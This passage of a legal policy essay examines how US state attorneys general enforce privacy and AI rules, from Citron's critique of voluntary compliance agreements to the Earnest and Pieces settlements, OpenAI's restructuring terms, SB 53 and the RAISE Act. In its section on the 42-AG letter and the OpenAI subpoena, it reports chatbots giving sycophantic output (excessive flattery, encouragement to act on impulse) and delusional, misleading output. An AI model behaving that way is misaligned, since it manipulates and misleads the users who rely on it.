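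### What happens when a company breaks an AVC

Citron's main criticism of AG offices concerns the agreements themselves. If a company breaks a typical AVC, the breach is prima facie evidence of lawbreaking, which is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it. But the company owes nothing until the AG sues and wins. Citron warns that companies may come to see such agreements as "paper tigers".

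In Maryland and Iowa, by contrast, breaking an informal agreement can bring an immediate penalty. Nathan Blake, an assistant AG in Iowa, thought these agreements could influence companies as much as court-approved settlements do, provided that a breach puts the company in contempt and the public can easily read the terms. States can also enforce multistate AVCs directly or seek sanctions, and Citron cites PointRoll's as an example. Her criticism therefore applies mainly to agreements with a single state, and much less to the kind Google signed.

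Citron does not report how often companies break AVCs, so it is hard to know how serious the problem is. She says that most state investigations end in informal agreements, but she gives five-year counts for only three states:

| State | AVCs | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 11 | 7 settlement agreements, 3 judgments, 1 ongoing case |
| California | 0 | 5 lawsuits, all settled |
| Massachusetts | 2 | 7 consent judgments (settlements entered by a court) |

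AVCs make up only 13 of these 36 matters. This does not refute Citron, since she chose California and Massachusetts partly because they prefer to litigate, but a national total would have been better evidence.

Citron wants every assurance of voluntary compliance (AVC) to treat a breach of its terms as a violation of the law. Independent auditors would check compliance and report directly to the state, which would impose strong sanctions on companies that failed to comply. Some AVCs already require audits but don't require companies to share the results with the state. She also wants offices to publish their agreements and explain the lessons, as the FTC does in blog posts. Offices that can afford it should sue more often, because a complaint publicly explains why the state thinks a practice is illegal.

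These changes have drawbacks. A company that faces an automatic penalty has less reason to sign, and the office may then have to choose between suing and giving up. Staff also told Citron that some confidential agreements had encouraged companies to comply on their own initiative. But Maryland, Iowa and the multistate groups already get companies to accept stronger terms, so seeking such terms looks feasible, although suing more often would be expensive.

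The penalty also has to be large enough to deter. New York's office once promised to seek more than $20 million from a notorious spammer but settled for $50,000. The spammer laughed and said the settlement would not change how he did business.

Strong terms also have to be clear. Dishman describes a 2018 case in which a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory. The order required a "reasonably designed" security program, and the court said this did not tell the company clearly enough what to do. The ban in Google's AVC is much more specific.

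Citron also suggests that AGs issue closing letters, which explain why an office dropped an investigation and so show companies what the law allows. She raises the idea of advisory opinions too. Sara Cable of the Massachusetts office objected that an advisory opinion could become outdated, that the office might later realize it had not fully understood the issue, and that the opinion could weaken its position in enforcement. These are good reasons to avoid broad advisory opinions, but they apply less to a closing letter, which an office can limit to what one company did at one time.

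### Later studies of AG enforcement

Dishman compared multistate data settlements with the FTC's, focusing on structural reforms, which are required changes to how a company runs itself. In its 2019 settlement with the FTC, for example, Facebook agreed to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Dishman found that AGs reuse established FTC terms and rely on the FTC's expertise, but also try new terms that the FTC can adopt. This supports Citron's view that state and federal enforcers strengthen each other.

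Citron thinks multistate agreements can harmonize privacy rules across the country, but Dishman found that their terms vary more than the FTC's. Because a different group of states signs each agreement, it is also unclear how to read them together.

Dishman also considers the multistate process less open than the FTC's. The FTC publishes a proposed settlement for thirty days of public comment, while AGs negotiate in private, and in some states no court has to approve the result. This strengthens Citron's case for publishing agreements, although publishing a finished agreement would not give outsiders a say in its terms.

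Bernstein and Frascella's figures show how much AGs work together. Their team collected press releases from 56 AG offices, including those of Washington, D.C., and five territories, and asked each office about missing actions. AGs acting alone, without a federal partner, brought 181 of the 222 cases and settlements. But when the team counted each state's participation separately and added public letters and investigations, the total rose to 2,328, of which 85 percent was multistate. That share is high because one joint letter or lawsuit can involve dozens of AGs.

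Cooperation also varied by subject. Multistate groups accounted for more than 90 percent of states' participation in data breach enforcement, but single states brought more than 90 percent of the cases about how companies collect and use personal data, the category closest to the Google case. Citron called cooperation the "overwhelming trend" in both privacy and data security, but these figures support her only on data security. The figures may understate cooperation, since Bernstein and Frascella generally treated a lawsuit as a single-state case if only one AG's name was on it.

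Dishman examined what companies agreed to do, and Bernstein and Frascella counted public enforcement actions, so neither study measures how companies behaved afterward. Bernstein and Frascella also warn against drawing statistical conclusions from their charts. Their totals combine AVCs with lawsuits and other settlements, so they cannot show whether offices took Citron's advice to rely on AVCs less. A study of the Google agreement's effect could compare which advertisers got around Safari's settings before and after November 2013, including firms that had signed no agreement.

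## From a bank screening database to AI

Google's agreement with the states covered how the company obtained data. In 2014 and 2015 New York's AG, Eric Schneiderman, went further by limiting what banks could do with data they were entitled to have.

Many banks screen new applicants through ChexSystems, a company that keeps a database of overdrafts, unpaid balances and suspected fraud. Schneiderman found that a listing could stop people from opening an account even if they had bounced only one check years earlier or had immediately repaid what they owed. Citron calls the database a blacklist. Lower-income people whom the banks turned away often paid to use check-cashing outlets instead.

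Capital One changed its policy first, in June 2014, according to PYMNTS's *NY Checks 'Yes' on Citibank Deal*. In January 2015 Citibank agreed to refuse applicants for past account abuse only if they had at least two reported incidents, with losses that totaled more than $500 and were still unpaid. Under these terms, Citibank could refuse someone with two unpaid $300 overdrafts but not someone with a single unpaid $800 overdraft. CU Times' *Citibank Revamps ChexSystems Screening* (2015) reported that the bank also kept using ChexSystems to look for fraud.

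Citron names Santander, Capital One and Citibank as banks that signed agreements. CU Times' *Attorney General Fights Unfair Account Screenings* (2015) reports that by October 2015 Chase and Amalgamated had made similar changes, and Schneiderman had written to 100 banks in the state about the agreements. Citron's article came out more than a year later but mentions neither fact. Both would have helped her address whether the agreements would influence other banks, which she left open. She also gives no figures on how many more people got accounts. A useful test would compare refusal rates at the five banks with rates at banks that only received the letter.

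### Why limits on use are contested

The Citibank agreement is a use restriction, a limit on what a company may do with personal data it obtained lawfully. The privacy protections AGs had won elsewhere would have done little for these applicants, who needed the bank to stop counting a bounced check against them. A privacy policy could have warned them that the bank would check the database, and a right to correct errors would not have removed an accurate record.

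Citron says privacy law is often silent on such limits because people disagree about what they should be. Discrimination law is an exception, since it bans some uses of personal data outright. She doesn't set out the disagreement, but the bank case illustrates it. Past overdrafts may help predict future ones, so a bank that ignores them may lose money and charge other customers more. But losing access to a bank account is a harsh penalty for one small mistake. Citibank's terms are a reasonable compromise because they let the bank act on repeated, unpaid losses, though Citron cites no evidence for the $500 threshold.

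AGs were moving cautiously on other uses. Connecticut's George Jepsen asked to meet with Apple about health data on its watch, and Lisa Madigan of Illinois raised concerns about WebMD and Weight Watchers. Federal health privacy law doesn't cover many such sites and services.

### Scoring, data brokers and stalking apps

Citron ends her article by urging AGs to act on practices that enforcers had mostly ignored, including the use of algorithms to score people from data about them. Her examples include scores for how likely someone is to take risks, do badly at a job or develop a mental illness. Some uses of these scores may fall outside both federal credit reporting law and discrimination law, so she wants AGs to restrict them under UDAP laws. She does not say which uses AGs should ban or how they would prove that a score was unfair.

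She also wants AGs to investigate data brokers, which sell files on people to employers, insurers and landlords. The files can be incomplete or misleading, and people rarely learn that they lost a job or an apartment because of one. Federal credit reporting law offers procedural protections, but Citron thinks AGs should seek stronger limits.

Stalking apps are an easier target because, in Citron's view, the whole business is arguably illegal already. A stalker installs the app on someone else's phone, and it secretly uploads that person's activity to a website where the stalker can watch in real time. Citron wants attorneys general to seek penalties and court orders against the apps' providers. She also wants states to update their wiretap laws so that selling the apps is clearly illegal.

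Citron argues that AGs can afford this work because together they have more resources than federal agencies. In a footnote, she compares the FTC's 2015 budget request of $293 million with the California Department of Justice's 2012 budget of $741 million. But that department also prosecutes crimes, so its total budget is a poor measure of what it could spend on privacy.

Citron writes here about "Big Data" and scoring, and does not analyze modern AI such as chatbots that generate text. State attorneys general have since used many of the tools she described against AI companies, but that doesn't show that they got the idea from her.

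### Massachusetts: guidance, then a settlement

Massachusetts began with guidance in April 2024, when AG Andrea Campbell's office issued the *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*. The advisory explains how existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI. The office reasoned that consumers usually cannot test an AI system or avoid its use.

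Some of its examples are specific enough to help a company. A supplier breaks the law if it calls a system fully automated when people do part of the work, claims without testing that a system is free from bias, or sells a system that works in tests but is not robust enough for real use.

Sara Cable, who worked in the same office, had warned Citron that advisory opinions could become outdated. The office reduced that risk by describing broad practices and saying that it expected to amend the list. It took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the definition still makes sense without the order. A bigger weakness is that the advisory explains what is illegal but not how much a company must do to comply. For example, a lender could not learn from it how much testing for bias would satisfy the office. The closing letters that Citron recommended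 could provide that detail.

In July 2025 the office settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, for $2.5 million. Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants, and a higher score brought a better interest rate. One input was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default on their loans. A reliable borrower could pay more because other people from the same college had defaulted.

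The office alleged that this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. A separate rule automatically rejected noncitizens without a green card. Earnest also allegedly gave some applicants the wrong reasons for rejecting them, because employees had to pick reasons from a menu that left out some of the factors in the models.

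The office relied on the state's UDAP law, arguing in part that Earnest had violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Earnest denied the allegations.

The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, is similar in form to an AVC. Under it, Earnest agreed not to use the default rate or a school's rank in any current or future model, a use restriction like Citibank's. The US Department of Education produces the default rates, and nobody accused Earnest of obtaining them improperly.

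The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) makes the change sound bigger than it was. Campbell's office announced that Earnest would discontinue the default rate and the immigration rule, but according to the agreement, Earnest had stopped using the default rate in September 2017 and the immigration rule in June 2023. The ban prevents Earnest from bringing them back, but the new duties probably matter more. Earnest must test its lending models for discrimination every year, keep records of the models' decisions for four years, and use models that people can interpret.

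The disputed refinancing model was fairly simple. People had chosen its variables and weights, so it resembled the scoring Citron had in mind in 2016. It was also an easier case than the ones that worried her most, because discrimination law already covered lending.

The agreement avoids several faults that Citron found in typical AVCs. The office published it in full, and a court can enforce it. Earnest must report on its compliance within about eleven months and then every year for three more years, into 2029. But Earnest may review itself, while Citron wanted independent auditors. The agreement also sets no automatic penalty for a breach, and the office must give Earnest ten days to respond before going to court.

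### Texas and the one-in-100,000 claim

Texas had already used an AVC against Pieces Technologies, a medical AI company in Dallas. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time so its product could summarize patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output that an AI system presents as fact.

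AG Ken Paxton's office concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is hard to establish, because reviewers would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident of it.

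The office brought the case under the state's UDAP law and filed the AVC in court in late August 2024. According to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, Pieces must clearly disclose its accuracy measures, warn customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, and make no unsubstantiated claims about accuracy.

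Pieces denied misrepresenting anything and objected to Paxton's announcement. Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, quoted the company as saying that the AVC did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates. That description is too narrow, since the terms Rangel lists include warnings about harms, but the company was right that the case was about its claims. Like Google in its settlement with the FTC, Pieces could satisfy much of the agreement by changing what it told people, and it did not have to make its summaries more accurate.

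Pieces paid no penalty, according to its statement in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The state can monitor compliance for five years, into 2029, but Pieces may ask to end the agreement after one. It could cite good compliance or changes in AI technology, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*. An early exit makes sense when accuracy measures may soon be out of date, but it also weakens an agreement that already placed little burden on the company, which was Citron's complaint about AVCs in general.

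### A joint letter and an investigation of OpenAI

On December 9, 2025, 42 AGs also wrote jointly to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that produce "sycophantic" or "delusional" output, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. Sycophantic output includes excessive flattery and encouragement to act on impulse. Delusional output includes content that is false or likely to mislead.

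The AGs argued that existing law might already make companies liable. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), which counts slightly fewer signers, reports that they called such outputs "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users). They also cited companies' duties to warn people about risks and to avoid marketing defective products.

The AGs wanted companies to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, according to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*. They asked for meetings and gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes, Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reported.

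This warning letter resembled the ones Kamala Harris sent to app companies in 2012 but was much vaguer. Anyone could check whether an app had the privacy policy Harris demanded, but every chatbot sometimes produces false statements, so companies need to know how much error is too much. States whose UDAP laws require no proof of harm may find these cases easier to bring, since many of the injuries are intangible.

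On June 12, 2026, several states served OpenAI with a subpoena, which works much like a CID. They asked for records on subjects including advertising, health data, minors and "model sycophancy", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reported that New York served the subpoena. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

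It is unclear how many states took part. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, put the number at 42, but the Associated Press gave no figure. The investigation covers some of the same issues as the December letter, though none of these reports shows that the letter led to it.

*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked a dozen AGs for details and got no answers. Secrecy is normal at this stage, but if the states later drop the case, the kind of closing letter Citron proposed would be especially useful to other AI companies.

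Florida's AG had separately sued OpenAI earlier that month, after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek help. Florida's lawsuit and the other states' document demands did not concern exactly the same conduct.

### The terms for OpenAI's restructuring

The California and Delaware AGs had a different kind of power over OpenAI in 2025, because AGs supervise the use of charitable assets and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both AGs not to oppose the change.

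The two attorneys general used that position to negotiate. On October 28, 2025, Delaware AG Kathleen Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California AG Rob Bonta announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Bonta also got OpenAI to commit to staying in California.

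Citron describes AGs negotiating informal agreements, but her study centers on consumer protection and privacy law rather than charity law. AGs used their charity powers to get terms from OpenAI that reach further than those for Earnest or Pieces, because they affect who decides whether a powerful model is safe to release. The AGs made the terms public, as Citron would have wanted. But the power to stop a release belongs to OpenAI's own committee, so the arrangement depends on the committee's willingness to use it. OpenAI has since filed for a public stock offering, which may increase the pressure to put revenue first.

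AGs cannot repeat this with most AI companies. Google and Meta, for example, did not start as charities, so charity law doesn't require them to get an AG's approval to reorganize.

### Statutes written for AI developers

Under a UDAP law, an AG has to show that a practice is unfair or deceptive. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the AG more specific duties to enforce. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Only the AG can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

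New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The AG can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws make a case easier to prove. If a developer reports an incident five days late, California's AG doesn't have to show that the delay hurt or misled anyone. Like CalOPPA, SB 53 gives the AG written commitments to enforce. It also has a similar weakness, because developers write much of the standard themselves and have a reason to promise as little as they can.

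The fines are also small for these companies. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Penalties under California's UDAP law could be higher if a court counted each affected user as a violation. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would total $1 million.

UDAP laws remain useful for ordinary harms, such as a false claim about accuracy or a chatbot that manipulates teenagers. They fit catastrophic risks less well. If someone used an AI model to attack a power grid, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. A company could also create serious risks by using a dangerous model internally, with no sale or advertisement for an AG to challenge. And an AG who waited for proof of injury would act too late to prevent the catastrophe.

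SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the AG may still have to rely on that office, or on an employee who comes forward under the law's whistleblower protections, to learn that a developer has broken its own rules.
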